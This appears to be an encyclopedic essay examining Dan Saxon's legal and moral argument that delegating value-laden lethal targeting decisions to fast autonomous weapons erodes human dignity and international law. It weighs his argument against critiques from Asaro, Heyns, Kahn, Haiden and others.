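# Dan Saxon's human dignity argument against fully autonomous lethal decision-making

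## Saxon's claim and his definition of human dignity

Dan Saxon's human dignity argument is a legal and moral case against letting weapons decide for themselves whom to kill, in war or in policing. Saxon is concerned mainly with the dignity of the people who stop making the decision, whereas most critics who appeal to dignity in the debate over autonomous weapons focus on the people such weapons kill. In his doctoral dissertation, *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law* (Saxon 2016), he rejects the usual question of whether a human or a machine should decide to use lethal force. He asks instead whether there are responsibilities of human reasoning that people should not delegate to machines, and concludes that there are. He argues that when people hand complex, value-laden judgments to weapons, they erode human dignity and, with it, international law. The main danger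 he sees is the speed of these weapons, "and not their autonomy per se", because weapons that exchange data and engage targets within microseconds leave people no time to think.

Saxon spent twelve years as a prosecutor at the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia and was legal adviser to the UN Commission of Inquiry for Syria in 2011 and 2012, according to Leiden University's staff page *Dan Saxon*. He taught at Leiden University College in The Hague from 2013 to 2017 and returned there in 2022.

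Saxon has made the argument at length in two works. His dissertation, which anyone can read online, dates from December 2016. His book, *Fighting Machines* (Saxon, 2021), came out in December 2021, though Leiden's list of his publications gives 2022. The central thesis is almost word for word the same in both, but the book has "moral judgement" where the dissertation has "complex, value-based judgments". Anna-Katharina Ferl (2022) quotes the book's version, from its first page, in her review.

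### The weapons and the law

Saxon's dissertation takes its definition of an autonomous weapon system from a 2012 US Department of Defense directive, which defines it as a weapon system that, once a person has activated it, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. This includes weapons that a person supervises and can override. The British armed forces used a much narrower definition, which required an autonomous system to understand higher-level intent and be as aware of its situation as a human would be. Autonomous weapons under the American definition already existed in 2016, and Saxon could point to the Brimstone, a missile already in British service.

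Suppose a commander wants to bomb a munitions factory beside a row of houses. International humanitarian law, the law on how to fight an armed conflict, first requires her to do everything feasible to verify that the factory is a military objective. Military necessity permits her to use only the force she needs for a legitimate military purpose, and only if the laws of war do not forbid it. If the first raid puts the factory out of action, a second raid that only adds to the suffering is not necessary. She must also take feasible precautions to spare the people in the houses. The rule of proportionality forbids the attack if the civilian harm she expects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage she anticipates.

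No formula settles that last judgment because, as Saxon notes in the dissertation, nobody can prove that a particular factory is worth a certain number of civilians. Lawyers disagree even about the upper limit on civilian losses. The International Committee of the Red Cross commentary states that they should never be extensive, while a later group of experts thought extensive losses may be lawful if the expected advantage is great enough. The commander has to weigh one kind of value against another, and this is what Saxon means by a value-based decision.

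Human rights law would treat the same building differently. Suppose an armed gang has occupied it in a country at peace. The police have no military advantage to weigh against bystanders' lives, and the gang members have a right to life too. In Saxon's summary, state agents may take life only through force that is absolutely necessary to defend someone from unlawful violence, to make a lawful arrest or prevent an escape, or to lawfully put down a riot or insurrection. Human rights law still applies during armed conflict, alongside humanitarian law, so an argument about autonomous weapons must address both.

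### Four propositions

In the first chapter of the dissertation Saxon commits himself to four propositions. In plain words, they are:

1. As autonomous weapons operate faster, their use will leave people fewer opportunities to reason and will lower the value of human reasoning.
2. When the use of these weapons undermines the value of human reasoning, which Saxon equates here with personal autonomy, their killing of human beings violates human dignity and therefore international law.
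3. The use of these weapons will undermine both the function of law and its application.
4. Designers must make humans and machines depend on each other, an approach he calls co-active design, so that the weapons slow to a pace at which people can obey the law and do the thinking that suits people better than machines.

Saxon's claim about the function of law depends on his view that law exists to adjust rights between persons, between a person and the state, and between states. Adjusting rights requires deliberation, and he thinks autonomous technology forces people to give up their power to deliberate.

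Saxon's position is narrower than the propositions sound. He argues for keeping people in charge of certain decisions, such as the commander's judgment about the factory and the houses, but not for banning every weapon that meets the American definition. On a separate sheet of nine propositions issued with the dissertation, he writes that the "unregulated" use of autonomous weapons will undermine law. He also accepts there that some uses can comply with humanitarian and human rights law, as long as humans make the assessments that involve complex and competing values. He would let machines gather information and make decisions that call for automatic or instinctive behaviour, in which he includes close-quarters combat.

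The step from lost reasoning to a breach of international law is the hardest to defend. It assumes that human dignity has some binding status in international law and that using one's own reason is part of dignity. The propositions do not supply either premise, but Saxon defends both in the dissertation's third chapter.

### The legal status of dignity

Saxon begins with the preamble to the United Nations Charter of 1945, in which the member states reaffirm their faith in "the dignity and worth of the human person". The Charter is a treaty, and states must perform their treaties in good faith. Saxon also relies on Article 2(4), which he reads as requiring states to comply with the purposes of the United Nations, and he counts respect for dignity among those purposes. For this he cites a dissenting opinion by Judge Weeramantry of the International Court of Justice. This is weak support, since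 a dissent is not binding and the Charter's own article on purposes mentions human rights but not dignity. He has stronger support from the American jurist Philip Jessup, who concluded in 1948 that the Charter already obliged its members to respect human dignity. But even Jessup thought further legislation would be needed to turn the duty into specific rules.

Several international treaties refer to human dignity. The Geneva Conventions of 1949 prohibit "outrages upon personal dignity". The two human rights covenants of 1966 describe the rights in them as deriving from the inherent dignity of the human person. By Saxon's count, the 2006 convention on disability refers to dignity nine times. The 2008 treaty on cluster munitions recognises the dignity of those weapons' victims. Judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal went further in the 1998 case of Anto Furundžija and called respect for human dignity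 the reason humanitarian law and human rights law exist.

Saxon himself raises an objection to giving human dignity legal force. In 1966 the International Court of Justice held that the preambular parts of the Charter are the "moral and political basis" for its legal rules, which implies that they are not rules. He answers that the border between law and morality is indeterminate, and that it would be illogical to deny legal force to a value that so many treaties contain, some of them in their operative articles. This answer is reasonable but limited, because an operative article binds a state only on the subject it covers. For example, a promise not to humiliate prisoners does not obviously commit a state to keeping its own officers thinking for themselves.

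As further evidence, Saxon cites a draft study by Doron Shultziner and Guy Carmi, which found that nearly 85% of countries used the term "human dignity" in their constitutions as of 2012. All 49 constitutions enacted between 2003 and 2012 contained it. Courts have often reasoned from the idea even where the text lacks the term, as in the United States Bill of Rights. These figures show that the term is close to universal, but they are much weaker evidence that countries agree on its meaning. Germany's constitution calls dignity inviolable without qualification, while Iran's, which Saxon also cites, makes it inviolate except in cases sanctioned by law.

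Saxon does not conclude from this material that international law has a rule protecting dignity. His reasons differ for each source of law.

Customary law arises when states follow a consistent practice because they believe the law obliges them to. States endorse dignity in their statements but constantly violate it, so Saxon finds no customary rule under the traditional test that obliges them to respect it. A more modern school of lawyers gives more weight to what states declare than to what they do, and might find such a rule. Saxon is unwilling to rest his case on a choice between the two schools. He does accept a minimal customary duty for states to commit themselves in law to protecting and promoting dignity.

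The Italian jurist Giorgio Del Vecchio argued that respect for dignity is a general principle of law, one of the broad notions that underlie particular rules across legal systems. Saxon thinks dignity is too broad for this category, which is meant for more exact ideas such as the presumption of innocence. For a similar reason, he does not call dignity a peremptory norm, a rule that no state may set aside. The bans on slavery, torture and aggression have fairly precise definitions, while he sees dignity as the value that underlies them and that a state attacks when it practises slavery.

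Saxon describes dignity's remaining role as that of a "guiding legal concept". He says states must start from dignity when they make and interpret more specific rules. Ferl quotes the same description from page 33 of Saxon's book, so Saxon kept to it there. For autonomous weapons, this means governments should start from dignity when they work out how existing rules, such as proportionality, apply.

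Saxon grants in a footnote that dignity is not an absolute value, and that a state may sometimes be justified in violating it. If so, a violation of dignity is not automatically a violation of international law, yet his second proposition infers one from the other with a "therefore". To support that inference, he has to show that delegating lethal decisions also breaches a particular rule, or that a particular rule forbids it when read in the light of dignity. A sceptic could add that if dignity is too broad to count as a general principle, that might be a reason to give it less legal force, rather than the higher place Saxon gives it.

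### Respect for rights and personal autonomy

In the dissertation, Saxon defines human dignity as respect for a person's human rights together with that person's personal autonomy. Personal autonomy here means a person's capacity and opportunity to reason, choose and bear responsibility, as distinct from the autonomy of a machine.

Saxon takes the part of his definition about respect from the philosopher Michael Rosen and from Peter Asaro, a campaigner against autonomous weapons whose own dignity argument Saxon later rejects. The drafters of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights put dignity into its first article to explain why people have rights. Saxon reasons that such dignity would be empty unless it included respect for the rights that come from it. He adds that the definition works for individual and group rights, both civil and economic, because it depends on whether a society respects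 the rights it has accepted. This makes the definition easy to apply across cultures, but it may also make it easy to satisfy for a society that has accepted very few rights.

Respect for rights alone would not support Saxon's conclusion, since a commander who lets a machine judge the attack on the factory does not obviously suffer disrespect from anyone. His argument therefore depends on including personal autonomy in the definition of human dignity, and he gives two main reasons for doing so.

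One of Saxon's arguments is that rights carry responsibilities. Following the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, he holds that a right-holder's dignity comes from our acknowledgment that she can bear the responsibility the right implies. He cites political leaders in a democracy, who cannot transfer their responsibilities, and Australia, Argentina and Peru, which require their citizens to vote. He also observes that people have often fought to gain responsibilities rather than to be rid of them, including the American colonists who wanted a say in their taxation, the women who campaigned for the vote, and the black South Africans who obtained the duties of full citizenship in 1993. He concludes that building structures that encourage people to delegate the responsibility for exercising rights would be the antithesis of respect. These examples suit self-government, but they fit a military commander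 less well, because in choosing a target she is using a state's power over other people's lives rather than claiming a share in decisions about her own.

Saxon's other reason, that thinking about values is a fundamental part of a person's identity, fits the commander better. He borrows the term "judgmental responsibility" from Ronald Dworkin. A person has this responsibility for an act when it is appropriate to judge her conduct against some standard. People spend their lives developing it, and never finish, as they try to fit their experience together with their moral and political values. On this view, the commander who weighs the factory against the houses is exercising a capacity that helps make her a person, and she loses something if she never has occasion to use it.

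Saxon argues that a person may not simply agree to lose her autonomy, because dignity obliges individuals to keep it as a matter of self-respect. A case he cites for a different purpose gives this some support. In 2002 the UN Human Rights Committee sided with France against Manuel Wackenheim, who wanted to keep earning his living in "dwarf-tossing" shows. The Committee accepted that public order, including considerations of dignity, could override his wish. But the case also creates a difficulty for Saxon, because the authorities protected Wackenheim's dignity by overruling his choice, and choice is half of Saxon's definition of dignity.

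The court decisions Saxon cites for autonomy itself concern people's control over their own lives. In *Pretty v United Kingdom*, the European Court of Human Rights considered a terminally ill woman's challenge to the ban on assisted suicide and treated personal autonomy as a principle that states may balance against public health and safety. In a Brazilian case, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights required respect for the autonomy of psychiatric patients. These judgments make it hard to deny that autonomy belongs in human rights law, but neither court had to consider whether that autonomy extends to a decision about killing someone else.

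The balance between the two components seems to have shifted in the book. According to Ferl, Saxon there understands dignity primarily as moral agency, the ability to make a moral judgment and answer for it, and he draws on Immanuel Kant for the idea. On this view, only humans can make moral judgments, because only they have the "ability to think and communicate about difficult concepts and values", and machines never will. That would explain why "moral judgement" replaced "value-based judgments" in the wording of his claim. It also makes the argument depend more on a prediction about what machines can become. In the dissertation, Saxon had allowed that autonomous weapons might one day meet the requirements of human rights law, but he still objected to delegating value-based decisions to them.

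## Whether a machine's decision violates the dignity of the people it kills

Critics concerned with the dignity of those killed hold that a machine's decision to kill wrongs its victims even when the attack satisfies every rule of targeting. A fair test of this view needs two attacks that differ only in who or what made the choice. Suppose a missile hits the munitions factory beside the row of houses, killing an enemy sergeant guarding it and a woman who lives next door. The factory is a lawful target and the expected civilian harm is not excessive. In one version, an officer studies the site, weighs the likely deaths and fires. In the other, a commander activates a weapon over a wide area, and its software selects the factory and launches the same missile, although nobody has considered that factory or those houses.

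### The case for the people killed

Peter Asaro would accept the officer's strike and condemn the other. In *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (2012), he argues that nobody may take human lives without an "informed and considered human decision" about those lives in each use of force. He separates the empirical question of whether a machine could make such decisions accurately from the moral question of whether it ought to make them. If software proved better than soldiers at telling fighters from civilians, he would have it advise the soldiers.

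Asaro finds this principle implicit in the law. His main example is a civilian who takes a direct part in hostilities and so becomes a lawful target. According to the Red Cross guidelines, the civilian's act must be likely to cause enough harm, must cause it directly, and must be designed to help one side against the other. To apply these tests, a person must understand intentions, social setting and military consequences. Asaro concludes that the law of war requires people to deliberate and does not prescribe a calculation. He adds that commanders may pass the authority to kill only to someone who can answer for its use, which a machine cannot do. Without human control and responsibility, he argues, nothing can guarantee that a killing is not arbitrary.

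Asaro's principle also sets a demanding standard for human decisions. He says that a poorly trained person who has to approve targets on a screen without time to deliberate may be no better than an automaton. If the officer at the factory had three seconds to decide, Asaro would object to that strike too.

Christof Heyns (2017), a human rights lawyer and former UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argues in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life* that a person whom soldiers may lawfully kill keeps his other rights, including the right to dignity. He relies on the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, which reads the right to life as a right to a dignified life. Dignity in this sense entitles each person to be treated as a separate and irreplaceable individual. Software, however, responds to people generically, applying decisions that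 programmers made in advance about hypothetical cases. Heyns compares this to a mandatory death penalty, under which a legislature condemns everyone who meets certain criteria and the judge cannot consider the individual defendant.

Heyns also argues that machines do not understand the importance of life or what it means to take it. Some humans don't understand this either, but he thinks machines never can. A person whom a machine targets therefore becomes an object to destroy and has nobody to appeal to for mercy. Heyns admits that most people under attack have no realistic chance of such an appeal, but he wants to preserve the hope of one. The German pilot Franz Stigler showed mercy of this kind in December 1943, when he escorted a crippled Allied bomber to safety although shooting it down would have qualified him for a Knight's Cross. For Heyns, an attack by humans must be lawful and a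 person must also judge it to be warranted, and full autonomy removes the second requirement.

Heyns distinguishes a good death from a bad one and says that how a life ends affects its meaning. He concedes that the rocket is the same whoever or whatever releases it. He answers the objection that the dead cannot care who fired by saying that the prospect of death by a machine's decision already affects the dignity of people who have to live with it.

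The sergeant and the woman next door have different complaints. Heyns acknowledges that commanders may attack enemy soldiers because of their status, without judging each one individually, so he is asking for more than the law of war requires when he asks for individual consideration of the sergeant. The woman is not a target, and the officer may never learn that she exists. Heyns thinks incidental casualties like her are even more clearly reduced to objects, but the officer's strike has much the same fault, because the officer also counts her as one of a number of expected deaths. Her better complaint is that nobody asked, in the software's strike, whether attacking the factory was worth the risk to the people around it.

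Heyns could accept some weapons that fire by themselves, such as one that enters a building to kill a commander whom a person has identified, provided that it strikes soon after its release. He thinks that meaningful human control removes the problem of reducing people to objects, but this standard still has no agreed definition.

### Saxon's replies

In the fourth chapter of his dissertation, Saxon replies mainly to a 2014 talk in which Asaro said that people deserve a valid reason for the loss of their lives, and that fixed algorithms rule out moral growth. Saxon grants that the argument has "some merit", because soldiers do sometimes hold back. At Fredericksburg in 1862, Confederate forces declined to attack a weakened Union army, and one of their officers later explained that they had no appetite for more bloodshed. Saxon accepts that a robotic weapon would lack this kind of sympathy,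 but he rejects on several grounds Asaro's conclusion that a machine's decision violates the dignity of the people it kills.

He points out that the law of war gives nobody a right to an explanation. Soldiers may kill enemy soldiers without explaining themselves, and civilians who die in a proportionate attack will rarely know the reasoning behind it. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the attacker owes the victim an explanation. It does not answer Asaro, who requires in his 2012 article that a human being has weighed the decision, whether or not the victim ever hears of it. The officer's strike meets that requirement even if he tells the sergeant nothing.

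Saxon also argues that the law sometimes permits losses of dignity. A state defending its own territory against invasion may destroy things its civilians need to survive, for example by flooding low-lying land, if imperative military necessity requires it. The official commentary mentions no duty to explain this to the people affected. The example shows that other considerations can outweigh dignity, but it does not show that the sergeant loses nothing, because someone whose dignity is outweighed has still lost something. It also creates a difficulty for Saxon, because if military necessity can justify a loss of dignity for civilians, a government could claim that it justifies one for the officers who hand over their decisions.

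Saxon's most important reply is that dignity depends on how people are treated and why, "not who or what is treating us". He thinks Asaro partly confuses the loss of life with the loss of dignity, which often has more to do with how people live than with how they die. Survivors told the journalist Vasily Grossman that living in Treblinka was many times more terrible than dying there. An autonomous weapon could degrade its victims if somebody designed it to humiliate them, but Saxon sees little incentive for a state to do this, and such a design would break the ban on unnecessary suffering. On this view, the sergeant receives the same treatment in both strikes. Asaro and Heyns would reply that having one's life weighed by another person is a form of treatment, so how a victim is treated depends partly on who makes the decision. Saxon does not refute this in the chapter. His examples show that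 a person can lose dignity without losing life, but Asaro and Heyns can accept that.

Saxon observes that many human beings also fail to grow morally. He cites Hannah Arendt's view that perfectly normal people may be unable to tell right from wrong, and the Islamic State's execution of captured soldiers and enslavement of Yezidi women. He also quotes Jakob Kellenberger, then president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, who said in 2011 that a robot could be programmed to behave more ethically than a human being. This is strong evidence against trusting soldiers merely because they are human. But Heyns's claim is about the capacity to grow. A cruel officer can still change his mind about the factory, and Heyns thinks that possibility matters even when nobody acts on it.

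### The judgments

Saxon cites several court decisions to support his distinction between life and dignity. In 2001, judges of the Yugoslavia tribunal held in the *Kvočka* case that murder "in and of itself" is not an outrage upon personal dignity. They reasoned that murder causes death, whereas the crime of outrage concerns serious humiliation, degradation and other attacks on dignity.

The European Court of Human Rights examines alleged violations of the right to life separately from inhuman or degrading treatment. In *Akpınar and Altun v Turkey* (2007), security forces had presented a father with the mutilated body of his son. The Court found that the father had suffered degrading treatment but the son had not, because the human quality ends at death. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights makes a similar distinction. In *Durand and Ugarte v Peru* (2000), it held that an arbitrary killing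 does not by itself breach the ban on cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment. In a 2003 case, it found that Honduras had violated Juan Humberto Sánchez's right to life and, separately, had subjected his relatives to cruel treatment, because they had endured a week of uncertainty and then seen the signs of violence on his body.

The International Criminal Court's 2008 decision confirming the charges against Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader, is less helpful to Saxon. The judges described the crime of outrage as one against people in the hands of the opposing side, a description that fits prisoners better than people under fire. But they also counted burying corpses in latrine pits as an outrage, since the Court's definition of the crime covers dead persons. Saxon correctly replies that the judges extended the crime to mistreating bodies, not to killing, but the decision still weakens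 the idea that dignity concerns only what a living person can experience. Under the same definition, the victim need not be aware of the humiliation, so the sergeant's ignorance of who or what fired does not rule out an injury to his dignity.

In 2006 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down part of a law that allowed the defence minister to order a hijacked airliner shot down. Saxon reports in a footnote that the court called human life "the vital basis of human dignity" and that a German state which violates the right to life also offends dignity. The philosopher Patrick Lin, in Defense One's *Do Killer Robots Violate Human Rights?*, explains that the law would have treated the passengers as part of the aircraft and as numbers to weigh against the people on the ground. Heyns compares legislators and programmers who decide in advance that a category of people may die.

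The comparison is limited because the passengers were innocent people whom the state would have sacrificed to save others, while the sergeant is a lawful target. The judgment supports the claim that killing can violate dignity, contrary to Saxon's reading of the international cases. But the court struck down the law even though a human minister would have given the order, which supports Saxon's view that how people are treated matters more than whether a person or a machine decides.

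None of these courts had to consider a machine that selects its own targets, and definitions of crimes are a poor guide to the moral question. A criminal court has to distinguish one offence from another, and an act may wrong someone without fitting the definition of a particular crime. The judgments show that Asaro cannot find his principle in the existing offence of outrage upon dignity, but the principle could still be true. Saxon could hardly claim that the judgments refute it, because no court has made it an offence to deprive an officer of the chance to reason either.

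Saxon's own definition of dignity complicates the matter further. In the dissertation, dignity includes respect for a person's human rights, so a killing that violates the right to life should also fail to respect dignity. Saxon avoids this result by confining his rebuttal to the "otherwise lawful" use of force. Asaro and Heyns, however, think that killing without human deliberation is arbitrary and so never lawful. Much therefore depends on whether "arbitrary" describes the outcome of a decision or how someone reached it. Saxon says in a footnote that Heyns offers "little support" for his reading, but Saxon does not develop a rival reading in the chapter.

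### Ordinary deaths in war

A simpler objection is that deaths in war are rarely dignified, whoever causes them. Paul Scharre, quoted in The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons*, calls the appeal to dignity "almost bizarre" and says combatants have no legal, ethical or historical tradition of granting their enemies a dignified death. Lin notes that very few soldiers think about an enemy's moral worth when they fire, and that some act out of hatred. He doubts that a clean shot from a machine is less dignified than a messy one from a person. Nobody requires a bullet or a guided missile to show respect, and he suggests it may be a category mistake to require it of an autonomous weapon.

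These points count heavily against the idea of a good death in battle, since the sergeant dies of the same wounds in both strikes and the officer may have felt nothing. They count for less against an argument about how the attacker reached the decision. In *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023), Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz argue that the injury lies in the targeting process, not in its physical effect. In their view, people deserve not to be prey to systems that cannot assess their moral worth and that turn them into statistically processed objects available for attack. Lin's comparison with the missile does not answer this argument, because a guided missile ordinarily carries out a person's choice. He does suggest that the people who design and deploy the weapon could do the moral reflection earlier, but in the example those people never considered this particular factory.

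Deane-Peter Baker, a military ethicist, raises a practical difficulty in *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (2018). He expects armed forces to prefer weapons that can run autonomously or under remote control. Investigators at the ruined factory could not tell from outside which mode the weapon had been in, so they could not say whether the attack had violated the sergeant's dignity. Baker accepts that an undetected wrong, such as a peeping Tom's, is still a wrong, but he considers an invisible injury an awkward basis for rules that mostly aim to reduce physical suffering. He also finds no convincing account of how the injury comes about.

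In *Robots and respect* (2016), Robert Sparrow concedes that the case for calling autonomous weapons evil in themselves is weaker than critics have sometimes maintained, but he still thinks it is strong enough to demand a ban.

### Acting as a responsible combatant would

If respect depends on conduct, a weapon might meet its requirements without understanding anything. Kahn (2022), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*, proposes that a weapon meets a basic standard of respect when it acts as a responsible combatant would. In a just war, this means that the weapon's action is militarily necessary and that the weapon distinguishes combatants from non-combatants, does not target non-combatants, and minimizes incidental harm to them. Kahn leaves open whether any weapon can do this, and wrote in 2022 that machines would outperform well-trained soldiers in few contexts,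 if any.

Kahn's main argument uses three imagined cases. In the first, an officer fighting a just war needs to capture a position, but the only available soldiers are likely to attack civilians. She also has an autonomous weapon that is very good at telling civilians from fighters. Kahn thinks she may use it. In the second, capturing the position will also prevent large-scale assaults on the dignity of civilians, and he thinks dignity requires her to use the weapon. In the third, she also has disciplined soldiers, but the weapon is still better than they are at telling civilians from fighters. Kahn again concludes that she must use it, unless there is some other reason not to.

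Kahn takes seriously the reply that machine killing expresses contempt. Few people would mind if a university sent a robot to exterminate disease-carrying vermin in a derelict building, and critics say that sending one against soldiers puts the soldiers on the same level as vermin. Kahn grants for the sake of argument that this is an insult to dignity. But he ranks it below violations of basic dignity, such as torture and enslavement, which damage a person's ability to live a self-directed life. He counts the failure to protect civilians among these more serious violations, so he gives protecting them priority over avoiding an insult to combatants.

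This is a strong argument against an absolute ban based on the dignity of those killed, because the civilians whom a more careful weapon would spare have dignity too. Kahn's ranking is less secure. He admits that he states it "rather dogmatically", and a critic could answer that an insult which ends in death is not minor. His standard also omits proportionality. An attack can keep civilian deaths as low as possible and still kill too many for the advantage it brings, so a weapon could meet all four of Kahn's conditions without anyone judging whether the factory was worth the woman's life. Saxon thinks people must keep making that kind of judgement. Kahn lists Saxon's book among the works that favour prohibition, although Saxon's dissertation allows some uses of these weapons.

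In *Non-conscious on conscious violence*, Haiden (2025) tries to identify what the machine lacks by imagining a sophisticated weapon whose highest goal is to preserve human life. It risks its own destruction to avoid killing, and kills only to protect people. Such a machine would take more account of life than an exhausted soldier does. Haiden reasons that if Heyns would still object to it, his complaint must be that the machine is not conscious, rather than that it does not think. Without consciousness, it cannot appreciate that its victim has a point of view or feel the weight of having killed him.

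Haiden then asks why a machine's lack of consciousness should injure the victim, and finds that the leading arguments do not show that it necessarily does. He thinks the most promising one is that sending non-conscious agents to kill conscious beings undermines norms that matter to us. He concludes that the dispute is about how people express respect for conscious life. This makes the victim's complaint more plausible, because an act can express disregard even if its target feels nothing. People can dishonour a corpse in this way, and sending software to kill the sergeant might express a similar disregard. But the complaint also becomes less absolute, because such meanings depend partly on convention, and a society could come to see a more careful weapon as the more respectful choice.

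### Where Saxon agrees with them

Saxon is closer to Asaro and Heyns than his rebuttal suggests, because his second proposition also counts some killings by these weapons as violations of dignity. He rejects their view that the machine's decision violates the dignity of the dead, and instead locates the violation in the people who give up the decision. The sergeant suffers no more indignity from the software's strike than he would from the officer's missile, but the commander has given up a judgement that Saxon thinks a person should make.

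In his dissertation, Saxon says Asaro "misses a finer point" about speed. If fast algorithms reach the right decisions under the law, then in a practical and strictly legal sense "no harm is done". But people cannot follow the machine's reasoning as it happens or stop it when it goes wrong, and the records they read afterwards will not restore the meaning of the decision. He says this loss diminishes the dignity of operators and surviving victims, but he does not include the people killed.

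Asaro and Saxon therefore agree about many attacks but not all. Asaro would object to a slow autonomous weapon if no human had made a considered decision about each use of force. Saxon could accept it if people had already settled every question of competing values. Saxon's proposition is also less precise than his argument, because he identifies the violation with the killing. If the commander's injury comes from giving up the judgement about the factory, she suffers it even when the missile misses and nobody dies.

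## The dignity of the people who hand over the decision

Saxon has to explain what the commander loses when software decides, in her place, that the munitions factory is worth the danger to the houses beside it. His explanation runs through the fourth chapter of the dissertation and comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. A person's dignity includes reasoning about grave questions of value and answering for the result.
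2. Autonomous weapons will fight so fast that people can neither notice a machine's bad reasoning as it happens nor stop it.
3. The decision to kill therefore passes to software, and the people who used to make it cease to act as moral agents.
4. People who do not exercise judgement lose it, and over time fewer of them understand the law or can apply it.
5. The use of these weapons therefore violates the dignity of the living.

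In one passage, Saxon argues without relying on speed that handing responsibility for lethal force to machines reduces personal autonomy and so violates dignity. Yet he concludes that neither a weapon's autonomy nor its use "per se" undermines dignity. These claims are consistent if delegation violates dignity only when the decisions are value-based, and if speed matters because it makes people delegate those decisions along with routine ones.

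The fourth premise rests on Saxon's argument that sound judgement grows out of reflection on important experiences, one's own and other people's, and often means departing from absolute values. He cites his interview with Allen Borelli, a former US Army intelligence specialist, who said that soldiers can enter a place and get a feeling about it that is often correct. A commander whose software has handled every attack like the one on the factory would never acquire that feeling. Laws strengthen respect for moral values and give people a sense of taking part in their community's affairs, and Saxon expects both effects to weaken too as people leave legal decisions to machines. He supports this with legal philosophy, but does not point to any army whose judgement declined after it automated its decisions.

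In Saxon's account, operators, whether soldiers or police, lose dignity first. Citizens lose it more slowly, as they become less able to deal with difficult problems and exercise their rights. Saxon also includes surviving victims, such as the husband of the woman next door, because he could not learn from the weapon's records what the decision meant. This fits badly with Saxon's reply to Asaro that the law of war gives nobody a right to an explanation. If the widower has no right to an officer's reasons, it is unclear why the absence of reasons should harm his dignity. Saxon might answer that an officer at least has reasons, and that a court could ask for them.

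Heyns made the central claim before Saxon did. The dissertation quotes Heyns's remark to a UN meeting of experts in April 2015 that people who leave such decisions to a computer "cease to be moral agents". Heyns (2017) later wrote that autonomous force can affect the dignity of everyone on the side that deploys it, because the weapons act in their name. He added that autonomous weapons under meaningful human control might enhance dignity by giving people more command over the results of their actions. Heyns treats the deploying side's dignity as one consideration alongside the dignity of the people killed, while Saxon makes it the main one and ties it to speed.

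### How much time people would have

In a hypothetical case, a weapon system carries out 20 engagements in 60 seconds, and one supervisor can cancel any of them. If she divides her time equally, she has three seconds for each. In that time she must see what the system is about to attack, estimate the harm to civilians, weigh it against the military advantage and press a button if she disagrees. Nobody could think through the attack on the factory that quickly.

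She need not spend the same time on every target, though. If 18 of them are missiles over open sea, and she can approve each in one second, she has 21 seconds for each of the other two. Ten supervisors sharing the work would have 30 seconds per engagement, provided the weapon could wait that long. And if she decided before the battle that the system may shoot down any missile approaching her ship, she has already made the judgement that matters. Speed takes a value-based decision away from people only when a fast engagement raises a question that nobody settled beforehand.

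The best-known fast weapons seldom raise such questions. In the Lawfare article *(Un)Dignified Killer Robots?*, Adam Saxton (2016), who is not Dan Saxon, reported that more than 30 countries had human-supervised autonomous weapons such as the Phalanx, a last line of defence against missiles and rockets. Dan Saxon would let machines make automatic decisions of this kind.

Military planners want speed for much more than missile defence. *Crimes of Dispassion* quotes General John Murray, who asked a military academy audience in 2021 whether a human could make 100 individual decisions about which robots in a swarm to engage, and whether a human was needed at all. It also describes an American plan to connect the sensors and weapons of all the services. The defence officials behind it expected that future conflicts might require decisions within hours, minutes or even seconds, while the existing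 process took days. These statements are good evidence of what armed forces want, but not of how anyone performed in battle.

More recent practice mostly involves software that advises people. In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) write that fully autonomous weapons still lie largely in the future, but that several armed forces already use AI to analyse intelligence and recommend targets. Their main example is Israel's use of such systems in Gaza, where a person must still approve each attack, at least nominally. They think the speed at which these systems find targets may have contributed to the very high number of civilian deaths, but they also mention anger, loose interpretations of the law and the presence of militants among civilians. Because of these other possible causes, the Gaza case cannot show how speed alone affects human judgement.

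Researchers disagree about how readily people defer to a machine's recommendation. *Crimes of Dispassion* treats automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much, as well documented. Shany and Shereshevsky call the extent of deference to military AI an open question that needs much more study, and the experiments they summarise have mixed results. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) asked members of the public to identify what they saw in a surveillance task. Participants trusted highly trained people over highly trained AI, but they had more confidence in poorly trained AI than in poorly trained people. Greater familiarity with AI made them more likely to rely on it. In a 2022 study by Horowitz and Erik Lin-Greenberg, national security experts were less likely to start military action when AI had analysed the intelligence than when human analysts had.

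These results count against the idea that people always defer to machines. But they concern whom people trust, and Saxon's second premise would apply even to a supervisor who distrusts the machine, if she has no time to catch its mistakes. The premise is plausible for cases like the invented one, but these experiments don't measure how often such cases arise.

Slowing weapons down, as Saxon proposes, might not by itself return the decision to people. In April 2025 Human Rights Watch warned that weapons relying on AI may reach their conclusions through "black box" processes that operators cannot understand. If so, a supervisor could spend an hour on the factory and still not know why the software had chosen it, and Saxon's worry would extend to slow weapons too.

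### Autopilots, danger and trauma

Saxon acknowledges that people already let machines do important things, such as fly airliners on autopilot, drive cars and steer the New Horizons spacecraft past Pluto. He replies that these machines follow "mechanical" rules about matters such as altitude and speed limits, which normally require little human thought, whereas a weapon would have to apply complex and sometimes contradictory values in changing circumstances. This contrast holds well for the autopilot but less well for the car. Heyns points out that a self-driving car may have to choose between hitting several people and swerving into one pedestrian, which is certainly a question of value. He answers that designers build cars to avoid such harm and weapons to inflict it. This distinction is sound, but it depends on the machine's purpose rather than on how hard the decision is.

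Another objection is that soldiers and police officers should not have to face more danger to keep their moral agency. Saxon admits "a certain arrogance" in denying them weapons that might protect them. He also cites the lawyer Myres McDougal, who defended American hydrogen bomb tests in 1955 by arguing that totalitarian states would not respect limits that others imposed on themselves. Saxon replies that it is folly to destroy dignity and freedom in the pursuit of strategic advantage. This restates his position and gives a soldier under fire little reason to accept it. He concedes at the end of the chapter that arguments about dignity will not easily override the need of soldiers and armies to survive.

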